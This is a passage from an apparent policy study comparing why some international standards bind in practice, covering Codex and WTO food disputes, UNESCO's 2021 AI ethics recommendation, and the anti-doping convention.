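- Article 3.3 lets a member protect its people more strictly than the international standard would, if it has a scientific justification or has chosen a higher level of protection in line with Article 5.
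- Article 5.1 requires members to base their measures on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances".

In practice, a stricter rule needs a risk assessment under Article 5.1, even though Article 3.3 seems to let a member choose between scientific evidence and a political decision. Where the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure, but the member must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

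The table applies these provisions to four possible national rules on ractopamine in beef muscle.

| National rule | Position under the SPS Agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 micrograms per kg, the Codex limit | Conforms to Codex, so panels presume it lawful |
| The Codex limit, combined with different rules on testing | May be "based on" Codex, but gets no presumption |
| A complete ban | Stricter than Codex, so the country needs a risk assessment |
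| 30 micrograms per kg, the American limit | Laxer than Codex, but foreign exporters have no reason to complain |

The agreement therefore puts pressure mainly on countries whose rules are stricter than Codex. Countries with laxer rules feel pressure only from importers, who can refuse their food. ICAO's standards are a minimum, which other governments enforce by turning away aircraft and pilots. A Codex limit works more like a ceiling on strictness, since a government that sets a stricter one has to justify it.

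A country's consent to a Codex standard also matters less than it did. Veggeland and Borgen point out that a country voting against a standard is as open to a WTO complaint as one voting for it. A state can stay within the law at ICAO by notifying a difference from a standard, but that is not enough under WTO rules.

The WTO also made rulings harder to avoid. Under the earlier trade system, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. A WTO ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, up to the value of the trade the winner has lost.

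A parallel agreement on technical barriers to trade (TBT) covers product rules with other aims, such as those on names, labels and packaging. Its Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical regulations on "relevant international standards", unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, panels presume that a regulation in accordance with such a standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can try to prove otherwise. The TBT Agreement does not name Codex or any other body, so governments can also argue about whose standards count. By contrast, radio regulators who incorporate an ITU recommendation by reference name the text and usually the edition.

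### The beef hormones dispute

Many American and Canadian farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community banned the practice, and from January 1989 it also barred imports of meat from treated animals. The United States retaliated at once with 100 per cent tariffs on about $93 million of European goods a year, without authorisation from any international body.

A Codex standard would strengthen the exporters' case. In July 1995, six months after the WTO opened, draft limits for five hormones came before the Codex Alimentarius Commission at Step 8, the final stage of adoption. The European Community wanted to wait for a scientific conference it was holding later that year. Spain, speaking for the Community's member states, asked for a roll-call vote on adjourning the debate, and the motion failed by 31 votes to 28, with five abstentions. The United States then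 requested a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, according to the Commission's report. Fewer than a quarter of the members had voted for a standard that any WTO member could now cite against another. The Community's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted the Commission's own decision to be more transparent.

In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits "are not binding" on members (Hansard 1995). This was correct under Codex's own rules, but the United States obtained a WTO panel on the ban in May 1996, and Canada did the same that October.

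The panel ruled against the Community in its reports of 18 August 1997. According to a summary from the University of Reading, the panel found that the ban was not based on a risk assessment, that the Community treated similar risks inconsistently, and that the ban was not based on the Codex standards, which the panel regarded as mandatory.

The Community appealed, and on 16 January 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, rejected the panel's reading of Article 3.1. It held that "based on" does not mean "conform to", since a country can build on some parts of a standard and leave out others. The judges would not assume that governments had turned voluntary recommendations into binding rules without saying so clearly. They also held that the complaining country must present a case against a stricter rule before the country that made the rule has to defend it.

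The Community still lost, because its ban did not satisfy Article 5.1. The Community had relied on general studies of whether the hormones could cause cancer, which did not examine residues in meat from cattle treated to promote growth. One of the panel's experts put the risk from the added hormones at between zero and one in a million. The WTO appeal judges accepted that the panel had misread this estimate, but they did not think one scientist's opinion could support the ban. They also found that the panel should have considered the danger of farmers misusing the hormones, but the Community had not assessed that danger either.

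The Community missed its 13 May 1999 deadline to comply. The United States asked permission to raise tariffs on $202 million of trade a year, and Canada on C$75 million. Arbitrators estimated how much more beef each country would have sold without the ban, and in July 1999 they allowed $116.8 million and C$11.3 million. The United States imposed duties of 100 per cent on goods such as Roquefort cheese, foie gras and Dijon mustard.

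The EU kept its ban. In 2003 it adopted a new law that prohibited one of the hormones, oestradiol-17β, permanently and the other five provisionally, and argued that the tariffs should end. The United States and Canada disagreed, and in October 2008 the Appellate Body left open whether the new law complied. Under a deal with the United States, the EU began in 2009 to admit 20,000 tonnes a year of high-quality beef duty-free from cattle not treated with hormones. This quota later rose to 45,000 tonnes. The United States lifted the last of its tariffs in 2011. Other exporters used much of the quota, so in 2019 the EU agreed to gradually reserve 35,000 tonnes of it for American beef.

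The ruling made it more expensive to depart from a Codex standard, but not enough to change the EU's policy on hormones in beef. The American tariffs applied to less than a tenth of one per cent of what the EU sold to the United States in 1999, and European governments had voters who strongly disliked the hormones. A small country that depended on a single export market might well have given in.

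### The sardines ruling

The TBT Agreement had a clearer effect on fish labelling. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in European and North African waters. Peru exported a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard allowed sellers to call that fish sardines if they added a country, a region, the species or its common name, as in "Pacific sardines".

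In September 2002 the Appellate Body ruled for Peru, holding that the Codex text was a relevant international standard whether or not members had adopted it by consensus, and that a regulation that contradicts a standard is not based on it. The EU changed its regulation in 2003 to let Peru use the word "sardines" with a qualifying name. Teaching notes from the Jean Monnet Program (2006) ask whether this reasoning makes Codex standards binding in practice. The ruling came close to making the sardine standard binding, perhaps because changing a label costs little and few European voters cared about the label.

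### The end of the "gentlemen's club"

In November 1995 a member of the Codex secretariat told WTO delegates that the Commission was no longer a "gentlemen's club" and that its decisions now had a "semi-binding effect". Veggeland and Borgen write that governments had previously not obstructed standards they disliked, because they could ignore them. To test whether this behaviour had changed, the two researchers compared attendance before and after 1995 at the Committee on General Principles, which writes Codex's own working rules.

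| | 1989 | 1992 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries attending | 23 | 19 | 54 | 57 |
| Delegates | 62 | 58 | 193 | 193 |
| Delegates from the Cairns Group of farm exporters | 9 | 12 | 46 | 50 |
| Delegates from diplomatic services and trade, finance or foreign ministries | 10 | 10 | 32 | 41 |

Attendance more than doubled, while Codex's membership grew only from 144 in 1993 to 163 in 2002. The Cairns Group, an alliance of farm exporters that favour freer trade, had also begun to agree on its positions before Codex meetings. The evidence that diplomats displaced scientists is weaker. Veggeland and Borgen write that most delegates in 2000 and 2001 came from diplomatic services and economic or foreign ministries, but by their own counts the share was 17 per cent and 21 per cent. If ten such delegates attended in each of the earlier years, they already made up 16 or 17 per cent of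 the total.

Their account of the arguments is more persuasive. They attended the committee's meeting in Paris in April 2001 with the Norwegian delegation. The United States and the Cairns Group disagreed with the EU about whether Codex's principles for analysing risk should also guide governments, whether to mention precaution, and which factors besides science could count. The same two sides opposed each other in WTO farm negotiations. The committee settled none of the three questions. A WHO official reminded delegates that they should treat risk analysis as "a health issue with trade implications".

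At one session, some delegates asked the Codex Alimentarius Commission to rename a set of guidelines to avoid unexpected consequences at the WTO. The WTO's representative replied that small differences in a title would probably not matter. The guidelines passed by 46 votes to 16.

Codex had political fights before 1995 too. In 1991 a majority of members refused to adopt hormone limits, although governments were already negotiating the SPS Agreement. The two Norwegian researchers observed only one committee, and only after the 1995 change. They argue that national trade interests were less likely to show there than in a committee on a single product, because its subject was general, so finding them there strengthens the case somewhat.

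### The ractopamine vote

The limits for ractopamine reached Step 8 in 2008 and stayed there for four years. In *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012), the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy in Taipei, accused the EU of blocking the limits in committee and then in the Codex Commission, despite the findings of independent scientists. The EU bans such growth promoters in its own farming and in imported meat.

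On 5 July 2012 the Commission adopted the ractopamine limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. The 143 governments taking part were more than twice as many as in the hormone ballot. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada, which could now challenge other countries' bans more easily. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported that EU farm ministers deplored the decision that October. The EU kept its ban.

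The vote was useful to Taiwan's government, which wanted to admit American beef with traces of ractopamine. Opposition parties had asked it to wait for Codex. The day after the vote, *Opposition urged to change stance on US beef imports* (Shih, 2012) reported that a government spokesperson had asked the parties to reconsider. Later that month, the legislature relaxed the ractopamine ban for beef, and the government adopted the Codex limit for beef, although Taiwan, a WTO member, has no vote in Codex.

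Alemanno and Capodieci, in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, expected ractopamine to set off another endless transatlantic trade dispute. But in the ten years after the vote, no government took the EU's ban to a WTO panel. The hormones case had shown exporters that they could win in court and still not sell their beef. Many farmers instead raised some animals without the drug for markets that banned it.

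The same Commission session adopted more than 20 other new standards, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), so close votes are not typical of its work. But a disputed text can now wait a very long time for adoption. In 2015 members again failed to adopt limits for a hormone that raises milk yields, although a third expert assessment had supported them. The Commission left the limits at Step 8 after what DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) called a mammoth debate.

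### How far national law follows Codex

A Codex text still has no legal force inside a country until that country writes it into its own law, as the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts* explains. Nobody has a complete count of how often governments do so. Codex lost its own source of information, which was poor, when it abolished acceptances. The WTO could not easily replace it, because members did not have to notify rules based on international standards. WTO notifications therefore showed more about departures from Codex than about adoption. In 2005, Chile and other members asked for a way to monitor the use of Codex standards.

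Countries differ widely in how closely they follow Codex limits. Hong Kong took most of the limits in its 2014 regulation on pesticide residues from Codex. The EU considers each new Codex limit but sets its own, and where it has set none for a pesticide, it normally applies a very low default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. The United States campaigned for the Codex limits on ractopamine but allows three times as much in beef muscle and five times as much in pork. Countries that import much of their food and have few toxicologists gain the most from adopting Codex limits, since they get free expertise and protection from WTO complaints. Governments of large markets can afford their own scientists and can make exporters meet their limits.

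### The WTO without its appeals court

The legal pressure on governments to follow Codex has weakened since December 2019. The WTO's Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, and the United States had blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges were exceeding their powers. Appeals stopped when two of the last three judges finished their terms. Panels still hear disputes, but if the losing government appeals, the WTO cannot adopt the ruling or authorise retaliation until the appeal is heard. Losing governments can therefore in effect veto rulings, as they could before 1995.

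In December 2024 a WTO panel found that Panama's restrictions on food from Costa Rica broke the SPS Agreement. Panama appealed in January 2025 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, so Costa Rica cannot enforce the ruling through the WTO.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil, Australia and other members agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators as a substitute, and Japan and the United Kingdom joined later. A dispute over hormones between Canada and the EU could still end in an enforceable ruling, but one between the United States and the EU could do so only if the loser chose not to appeal. The EU has also given itself the power to retaliate against a government that appeals to the vacant Appellate Body, but this approach helps only members whose markets are large enough for retaliation to do real damage.

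The incentive to copy Codex has lasted better than WTO enforcement. Articles 3.2 and 5.1 of the SPS Agreement are still law, and a ministry that adopts the Codex limit avoids the cost of its own risk assessment and an argument with its trading partners. Governments still question each other's food rules in the WTO's SPS committee, and many regional trade agreements repeat the SPS Agreement's main duties. Small exporters have lost the most, because without an authorised penalty they have little leverage over a large importer.

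## Ethics of science and AI: UNESCO's recommendations

Countries had more reason to follow Codex standards once WTO panels began to judge national food rules against them. Nobody judges national policy in that way against the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. But UNESCO also produced a treaty against doping in sport, which binds more than 190 states and has a list of banned drugs that changes every year without ratification. UNESCO's legal powers alone therefore cannot explain why only the treaty is binding.

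### What UNESCO's constitution allows

Article IV of UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) allows the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, to adopt recommendations by a simple majority and international conventions by a two-thirds majority. Unlike the WHO's members, UNESCO's members cannot make regulations that bind every state that doesn't opt out. The constitution also bars UNESCO from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

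UNESCO members have two procedural duties that are legally binding even when the text itself is only a recommendation. Within a year of the end of the session that adopted the text, each state must submit it to its competent authorities, the bodies that could turn it into law or policy. For the recommendation on AI, that deadline was 24 November 2022. Article VIII then requires the state to report on what it has done. This is a little like ICAO's duty to comply or notify a difference, but a UNESCO member that reports having done nothing has met its obligation, and no other state can refuse it anything as a result.

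The General Conference also issues declarations. Article IV does not mention them, and states have no duty to submit them to anyone.

Governments chose the form of the AI text before they had seen a draft. In November 2019 the General Conference instructed UNESCO's director-general to prepare an instrument "in the form of a recommendation". The secretariat circulated a draft in September 2020, and 48 member states and two observers commented. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that 102 member states, just over half the membership, attended the negotiations in 2021. The United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, attended as an observer.

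### The 2021 recommendation

The recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs. It starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles follow from these, including fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. The recommendation then covers eleven policy areas: impact assessment, governance, data, development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy, and health.

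UNESCO recommends that states require ethical impact assessments of AI systems, investigate the harm they cause, and make sure people can tell whether they are dealing with a machine. States should not give AI systems legal personality. UNESCO also encourages states to consider certifying AI systems and recognising each other's certificates, as they do in aviation, though it lists this under "soft governance". Companies from countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to countries that have none.

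The principle on safety and security in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is two sentences long, and one of them is about access to training data. The policy area on education and research runs to more than ten paragraphs. This balance reflects UNESCO's remit of education, science and culture, and the recommendation's adoption a year before the release of ChatGPT.

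A few clauses are fairly definite, such as the one stating that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the states adopting this clause were known to use AI for mass surveillance. Those governments may have thought that the clause did not cover their programmes, since the recommendation does not define its terms, or they may have expected no consequences. Either way, their agreement is poor evidence that they intended to change anything.

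### Inspecting for human oversight

Human oversight is the principle closest to current worries about AI. Paragraph 36 lets people rely on AI systems for their effectiveness, but states that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability" and that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems".

Suppose an inspector wants to check this in a hospital where software sorts arriving emergency patients by urgency. A nurse must approve each ranking before it takes effect, and almost always does. On a busy shift, 240 patients arrive in eight hours, which leaves two minutes for each if the nurse does nothing else.

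| What the inspector needs to know | What the recommendation provides |
|---|---|
| Does the rule cover this software? | A broad description of AI, and a statement that no single definition is intended |
| Is the ranking a life and death decision? | No definition, though a wrong ranking can kill |
| Has the hospital ceded the decision? | No minimum for the time, information or authority a human reviewer needs |
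| Are exceptions allowed? | Yes, since the rule applies only "as a rule", but it names none |
| Which records must the hospital keep? | A general call for systems that people can audit and trace |
| Who may inspect, and with what powers? | Each state decides for itself |

Two honest inspectors could visit this hospital on the same day and reach opposite conclusions, because one might see a nurse approving every decision while the other sees a nurse approving whatever the software produces.

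In a testable version, a regulator could plant fifty wrong rankings a year and require the staff to catch at least forty-five. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is Level 4 on ICAO's language scale, which pilots and examiners can work with. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to this kind of rule in one narrow area. When certain systems identify a person at a distance, such as by face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, and an inspector can check whether two people signed. There are some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

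UNESCO's negotiators knew that their text was not a standard in this sense. In paragraph 64 they called on states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors could determine compliance objectively. Paragraph 69 adds that norms can "mature into best practices, laws and regulations". The recommendation therefore openly assumes that principles come first and standards follow, but it leaves the standards to others, without setting a deadline or putting any body in charge.

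### The readiness assessments

UNESCO's main tool for putting the text into practice is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a study of a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure for AI. UNESCO (2025) reported that more than 70 countries were carrying out the assessment. Chile was the first to finish and publish its report, according to Índice Latam. A Chilean consulting firm contracted by UNESCO did the work with the government in less than a year.

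The findings are mostly about development. Senegal's assessment found that farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside and in local languages. In Kenya, 17 per cent of people in rural areas had an internet connection, against 44 per cent in towns. South Africa's assessment found that 15 per cent of people had basic computer skills, about a third of the world average. India's assessment, which the government and UNESCO launched at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, covers governance, infrastructure and other areas, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*.

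None of these countries hosts a developer of frontier models. American companies make the strongest public models, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download. Neither the United States nor China appears to have published a readiness assessment. If so, none of the 70 or more countries hosts a frontier developer, or almost none if one counts second-rank developers elsewhere.

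UNESCO designed its readiness assessment for governments that want help. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes it as a diagnostic process for one country at a time, with no fixed rubric for comparing the content of national policies. The assessment ends in advice, and a government that ignores the advice is not marked down. ICAO's auditors, by contrast, ask every state the same questions and publish each state's result as a percentage.

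Outside donors pay for most of the work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has funded assessments in 15 countries. Japan has funded them in 24 and the European Commission in 18. That makes 57 countries if none of the projects overlap.

### The periodic reports

States submit the reports that Article VIII requires by answering a questionnaire. UNESCO asked governments to name a contact person by the end of September 2024. It treats each state's answers as that state's official report and publishes them only with the state's permission.

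Estonia, for example, reported that it had translated the recommendation into Estonian, shared it with three ministries and held a workshop for teachers in UNESCO's network of schools. It had not carried out a readiness assessment but was interested in one. The responding ministry said it would implement the recommendation largely through the EU's AI Act and Estonia's own plans for data and AI. The same legal adviser completed and certified the report.

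That answer makes it hard to give UNESCO much credit. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, seven months before the General Conference adopted the recommendation, and Estonia must apply the Act whatever UNESCO recommends. The binding laws Estonia listed were European and Estonian statutes on AI, data and public information. A state can truthfully report that its law matches the recommendation even if the recommendation had no part in making it.

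Companies also seem to look to the EU first. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* covers a study in which 13 per cent of companies claimed to follow a formal AI framework, and 53 per cent of those named the EU's AI Act, which is backed by large fines. That is about 7 in every 100 companies, compared with at most about 6 for all other frameworks combined if each company named only one.

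Chile offers the clearest sign that the recommendation has affected lawmaking. In May 2024, after the readiness assessment, Chile's government updated its national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI, presenting both as following UNESCO's recommendation. Chile had adopted its first AI policy in 2021, so it would probably have legislated at some point anyway. The assessment may have affected the timing and some of the content.

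### The case for the recommendation

Even so, there is a reasonable case for the recommendation. Agreement among 193 states, including China and Russia, is rare on any subject that touches human rights. A binding treaty on the same eleven policy areas would have taken many more years and lost many of those states. Estonia gains little from UNESCO's advice because it has European law and a digital ministry with its own specialists. Cambodia has more to gain, since a free diagnosis and a ready-made list of topics are useful to a government with less in place. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that the country had no finalised national AI strategy and that responsibility was split between institutions.

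The text has also given people a common vocabulary. Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean expressly aligned themselves with UNESCO's principles in the Santiago Declaration of 2023, as *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recounts. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which compares countries' policies, matches its indicators to UNESCO's principles one by one. A common vocabulary makes it easier to compare a law in Kenya with one in Brazil, and later negotiators would not have to start by arguing over which topics to cover.

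Influence of this kind is slow, and five years is a short time to judge it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights took eighteen years to lead to a covenant. But if we always allow more time, we can never judge a declaration a failure. A fairer test is whether the recommendation has led any government to accept a burden it would otherwise have avoided. Chile's bill comes closest so far, but no state is known to have given up a surveillance programme because of the recommendation.

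UNESCO's members adopted another recommendation in November 2025, after six years of work. It covers the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter brain activity (Smedley, 2025). Their longer record in bioethics gives a better idea of what such texts lead to.

### Cloning, from a declaration to a divided vote

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. That November UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights by acclamation. Article 11 says that practices contrary to human dignity, "such as reproductive cloning of human beings", shall not be permitted. The UN General Assembly endorsed the declaration a year later.

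In 2001 France and Germany proposed that the UN negotiate a convention against reproductive cloning. The ban looked like a good start for a treaty because it was specific, almost every government supported it, and a DNA test could show whether a child was a clone.

The talks broke down over cloning human embryos for research, which Article 11 did not mention. Scientists hoped to treat disease with stem cells from cloned embryos, but extracting the cells destroys the embryo. The United States, Costa Rica and many Catholic countries wanted a treaty that banned all human cloning. They thought that banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of creating embryos in order to destroy them. Britain, Belgium, China and others were permitting or planning such research and would not join a total ban. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the decision.

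Governments gave up on the treaty a year later. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". That wording lets each side decide which forms are incompatible. Britain announced at once that the declaration was not binding and would not affect its research.

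Governments adopted the 1997 declaration unanimously, but after eight years of work they were divided over a second one. They could agree on "human dignity" in 1997 because nobody had to say whether an embryo has it. Drafting a treaty required them to decide. Supporters of a narrow ban could have made their own treaty, but without some of the governments that cared most about the subject. Although the treaty failed, many countries have since outlawed reproductive cloning in national law, which was the aim of Article 11.

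### Doping, from a declaration to a binding list

Seven months after the vote on cloning, UNESCO's General Conference adopted the International Convention against Doping in Sport. It came into force in February 2007.

Athletes already had anti-doping rules, because sports federations had adopted a code written by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). WADA is a private foundation, set up in 1999 and run jointly by governments and the Olympic movement, and governments could not join its code as they would join a treaty. In March 2003 they signed a declaration of support in Copenhagen, which also announced their intention to negotiate a convention, and they finished the convention in two and a half years. The declaration did lead to a binding text, but the governments had already decided to negotiate one when they signed it.

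The convention has two binding annexes, WADA's Prohibited List and its rules on exemptions for athletes who need a banned medicine. Article 34 sets out how the annexes change:

1. WADA revises the list, usually once a year, and informs UNESCO's director-general.
2. The director-general notifies every party, and each has 45 days to object.
3. The parties are deemed to approve the change unless two-thirds of them object.
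4. The new list binds governments 45 days after the director-general announces the approval, except for any that have given notice that they do not accept it. Those remain bound by the old list.

The doping list is subject to one of the strongest forms of tacit acceptance, in which a rule takes effect unless enough governments object. Nearly 130 governments would have to object to stop a new list, while a simple majority of ICAO's members can stop a new aviation standard.

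The list also binds athletes directly, through the rules of their sports. In September 2015 WADA announced that it would ban meldonium, a heart drug, from 1 January 2016. The tennis player Maria Sharapova, who had taken it for years, tested positive that month at the Australian Open and said that she had not read the new list. The Court of Arbitration for Sport cut her two-year suspension to fifteen months.

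### Why sport allowed what ethics did not

Doping is a cooperation problem much like pollution, rather than an easy coordination problem, because each country wins more medals if its athletes cheat while the others stay clean. Sport therefore needed more than a clear rule.

Testability cannot be the whole explanation, since a laboratory can find a banned substance in a urine sample but could also identify a cloned child. Sport also had a body to decide what to ban. WADA may ban a substance that meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it may harm the athlete's health, or its use violates "the spirit of sport". The last criterion is as vague as anything in the recommendation on AI, but governments accept it because WADA turns it into a list of named substances every year and because they hold half the seats on its board. Nobody had similar authority to decide which kinds of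 cloning offend against human dignity. Governments would probably not have given it to anyone, because many of their voters had firm religious or moral views on embryos, whereas hardly any want to defend steroids.

The anti-doping convention also places most of the burden on athletes. It lets governments choose between legislation, regulation and administrative practice, and many of its clauses apply only "where appropriate". By contrast, a ban on embryo research would have closed laboratories, and rules against mass surveillance would restrict the governments that have to agree to them.

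Finally, sports authorities can withhold the right to compete or to host events. An athlete who fails a test cannot compete, and under WADA's code the International Olympic Committee may accept bids to host the Games only from countries that have joined the convention. Most governments care enough about the Olympics for this to matter, which probably helps explain why nearly every state ratified the convention.

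The system still has trouble with a government that cheats. Russia had ratified the convention before the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, but investigators for WADA later found that its sports ministry and security service had helped to swap athletes' urine samples there. UNESCO had no penalty to impose. The punishment came from the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which in December 2020 barred Russia's name, flag and anthem from the Olympics and world championships for two years, although Russian athletes could still compete as neutrals.

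### The United States and UNESCO

As of early December 2026, the United States is still a member of UNESCO, but its withdrawal is due to take effect on 31 December. The State Department announced the withdrawal in July 2025, and under UNESCO's constitution a notice takes effect at the end of the following year. The department accused the organisation of promoting divisive social and cultural causes and objected to its admission of Palestine as a member.

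This will be the third American departure. The United States left in 1984 and returned in 2003, then left again at the end of 2018 and returned in July 2023. It was not a member when UNESCO adopted the recommendation on AI, and it has been a member for only about three and a half of the recommendation's first five years. After December it will have no duty to report to UNESCO on AI ethics, and the country with the most advanced AI companies will not be covered by the only AI ethics text that nearly every other state has endorsed.

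UNESCO will also lose about 8 per cent of its budget. Members were already worried about money and withdrawals when the executive board met in October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025). The readiness assessments may suffer less than other programmes, since donors pay for so many of them.

The anti-doping convention is a separate treaty, which the United States ratified in 2008 and stayed in when it last left UNESCO. Unless it also withdraws from the convention, WADA's list will still bind the American government after its UNESCO membership ends. Relations with WADA are poor. The United States withheld its $3.6 million contribution for 2024 in a dispute over 23 Chinese swimmers who had tested positive for a banned heart drug in 2021 and were not suspended.

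## What separates the bodies whose standards bind

Four of the five bodies have issued both binding and voluntary texts, and the table has a separate row for each kind. Codex has issued only voluntary standards, but it has separate rows for the periods before and after the WTO opened in 1995.

| Instrument | Legal power in the founding text | Effect of a state's silence | Access condition | Testable content | National authority able to apply it | Outside checking | Observed compliance |
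|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standards | Yes: comply or notify a difference | The standard applies | Other states can refuse aircraft and crews, but not airports | High | Nearly everywhere, often short of staff | Mandatory audits; US and EU ratings | Average audit score 69.8% (2025) |
| ICAO recommended practices | No | None | Little | High | As above | Some audit questions | No separate score |
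| ITU Radio Regulations | Yes: treaty | Consent after 36 months | A place in the frequency register, for satellites | High | Nearly everywhere | Bureau and Board | Good on satellite filings, poor on jamming |
| ITU-T recommendations | No | None | Equipment that differs may not connect | High | Not needed | Customers | High for V.90, low for X.400 |
| International Health Regulations | Yes: regulations | The rules apply | None | Mixed | Lacking in many states | Voluntary evaluations | 23 of 72 states reported their travel restrictions (2020) |
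| WHO code on breast-milk substitutes | No | None | None | High | Most states | Counts of national laws | 32 of 194 states had closely matching laws (2022) |
| Codex standards to 1994 | No | Counted as non-acceptance | None | High | Mainly richer states | None | Five replies on food standards (1991) |
| Codex standards since 1995 | No, but WTO agreements rely on them | No protection from complaints | Export markets, through WTO rulings | High | Mainly richer states | WTO panels, on complaint | EU changed its sardine rule but kept its hormone ban |
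| UNESCO recommendation on AI | Only duties to submit and report | None | None | Low | Few states | None | No surveillance programme known to have ended |
| Anti-doping convention's Prohibited List | Yes, for states that ratify | Counts as approval | The right to compete and to host events | High | Most states | WADA and a sports court | Wide, with state-run cheating in Russia |

The last column mixes audit scores, counts of letters and single cases, because nobody has measured all these texts in the same way. It can still be used to find counterexamples. A feature is not sufficient to make a rule binding in practice if governments ignore a rule that has it, and it is not necessary if they follow a rule that lacks it.

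### Legal power and silence

Legal power is neither sufficient nor necessary for a body's standards to bind in practice. The International Health Regulations are law for 197 states, yet most of the governments that restricted travel in early 2020 did not report the restrictions to the WHO. Modem makers followed V.90 even though no treaty obliged them to.

At the WHO, whether a rule was binding seems to have made little difference. In 2010 its members adopted a voluntary code on recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that are short of them. Four years later, most informants in four high-income countries reported no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*. Most informants had said the same eleven months after the code's adoption. Two voluntary WHO codes had weak results, but so did the binding duty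 to report travel restrictions, and none of the three carries a penalty.

A legal duty gives other governments grounds to complain. That is why Iran could bring its complaint about Starlink, though winning the argument did not get the terminals switched off.

Treating silence as consent affects how many states a rule covers and how soon. The 2024 amendments to the Health Regulations cover nearly all the parties, and most of those governments did not have to do anything to accept them. But a government that accepted a rule by staying silent may be no more inclined to obey it. The Health Regulations have one of the widest memberships in the table and one of the weakest compliance records.

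### Access conditions

Comparing standards within one organisation is the fairest test of what makes them bind, because the members and procedures stay roughly the same. ICAO adopts all its standards the same way, but states score much better in its audits on airworthiness, where foreign governments can refuse an aircraft, than on airports. The Radio Regulations cover both satellite filings and jamming. The ITU can delete a satellite from its register, but it has no comparable penalty for a government that jams. More than 190 states have accepted UNESCO's binding list of drugs banned in sport, with the Olympics at stake, but states can ignore its recommendation on AI without penalty. Codex kept the same committees and voting rules in 1995, but its members fought harder over its standards once those could cost them export sales.

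Access conditions explain more of the differences in the table than any other column, but they do not always work. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef through years of American tariffs, Kyrgyzstan took twenty years to get its airlines off the EU's ban list, and Russia cheated at the Olympics it hosted. A threat to withhold access deters a government only if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the rule, which depends on how much it needs the market, what its voters want and how likely it is to be caught.

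Whoever controls access must also have the authority to withhold it for the breach in question. The Radio Regulations Board lacked that authority in the Starlink case. In disease control, governments do withhold access, but often from a country that has just followed the rules by reporting an outbreak.

### Coordination and testable content

People follow some rules, such as those on telephone numbers, even though no official withholds anything from those who don't. Coordination problems lead to compliance with little enforcement, but not always with the official standard, as the ITU found with its X.400 email standard. Standards can also bind without a coordination problem, since doping and airline inspection are both largely cooperation problems.

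Testable content comes closest to being a necessary condition. No text in the table with vague requirements has clearly changed what governments do, and even sport relies on a list of named substances. But the evidence is thin because it rests only on UNESCO's recommendation, the vaguer duties in the Health Regulations and a few clauses of the 2012 telecommunications treaty. Testable content is clearly not sufficient. Codex limits were just as exact before 1995, when hardly any government replied to the secretariat, and the breast-milk code is specific enough for an inspector to check compliance.

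Lack of national capacity explains why governments that want to comply fail to. Many states have aviation law but too few qualified inspectors, and many health ministries cannot monitor every district for unusual deaths. Lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure of Italy, which has a radio regulator but has for years let its FM stations interfere with broadcasts in neighbouring countries.

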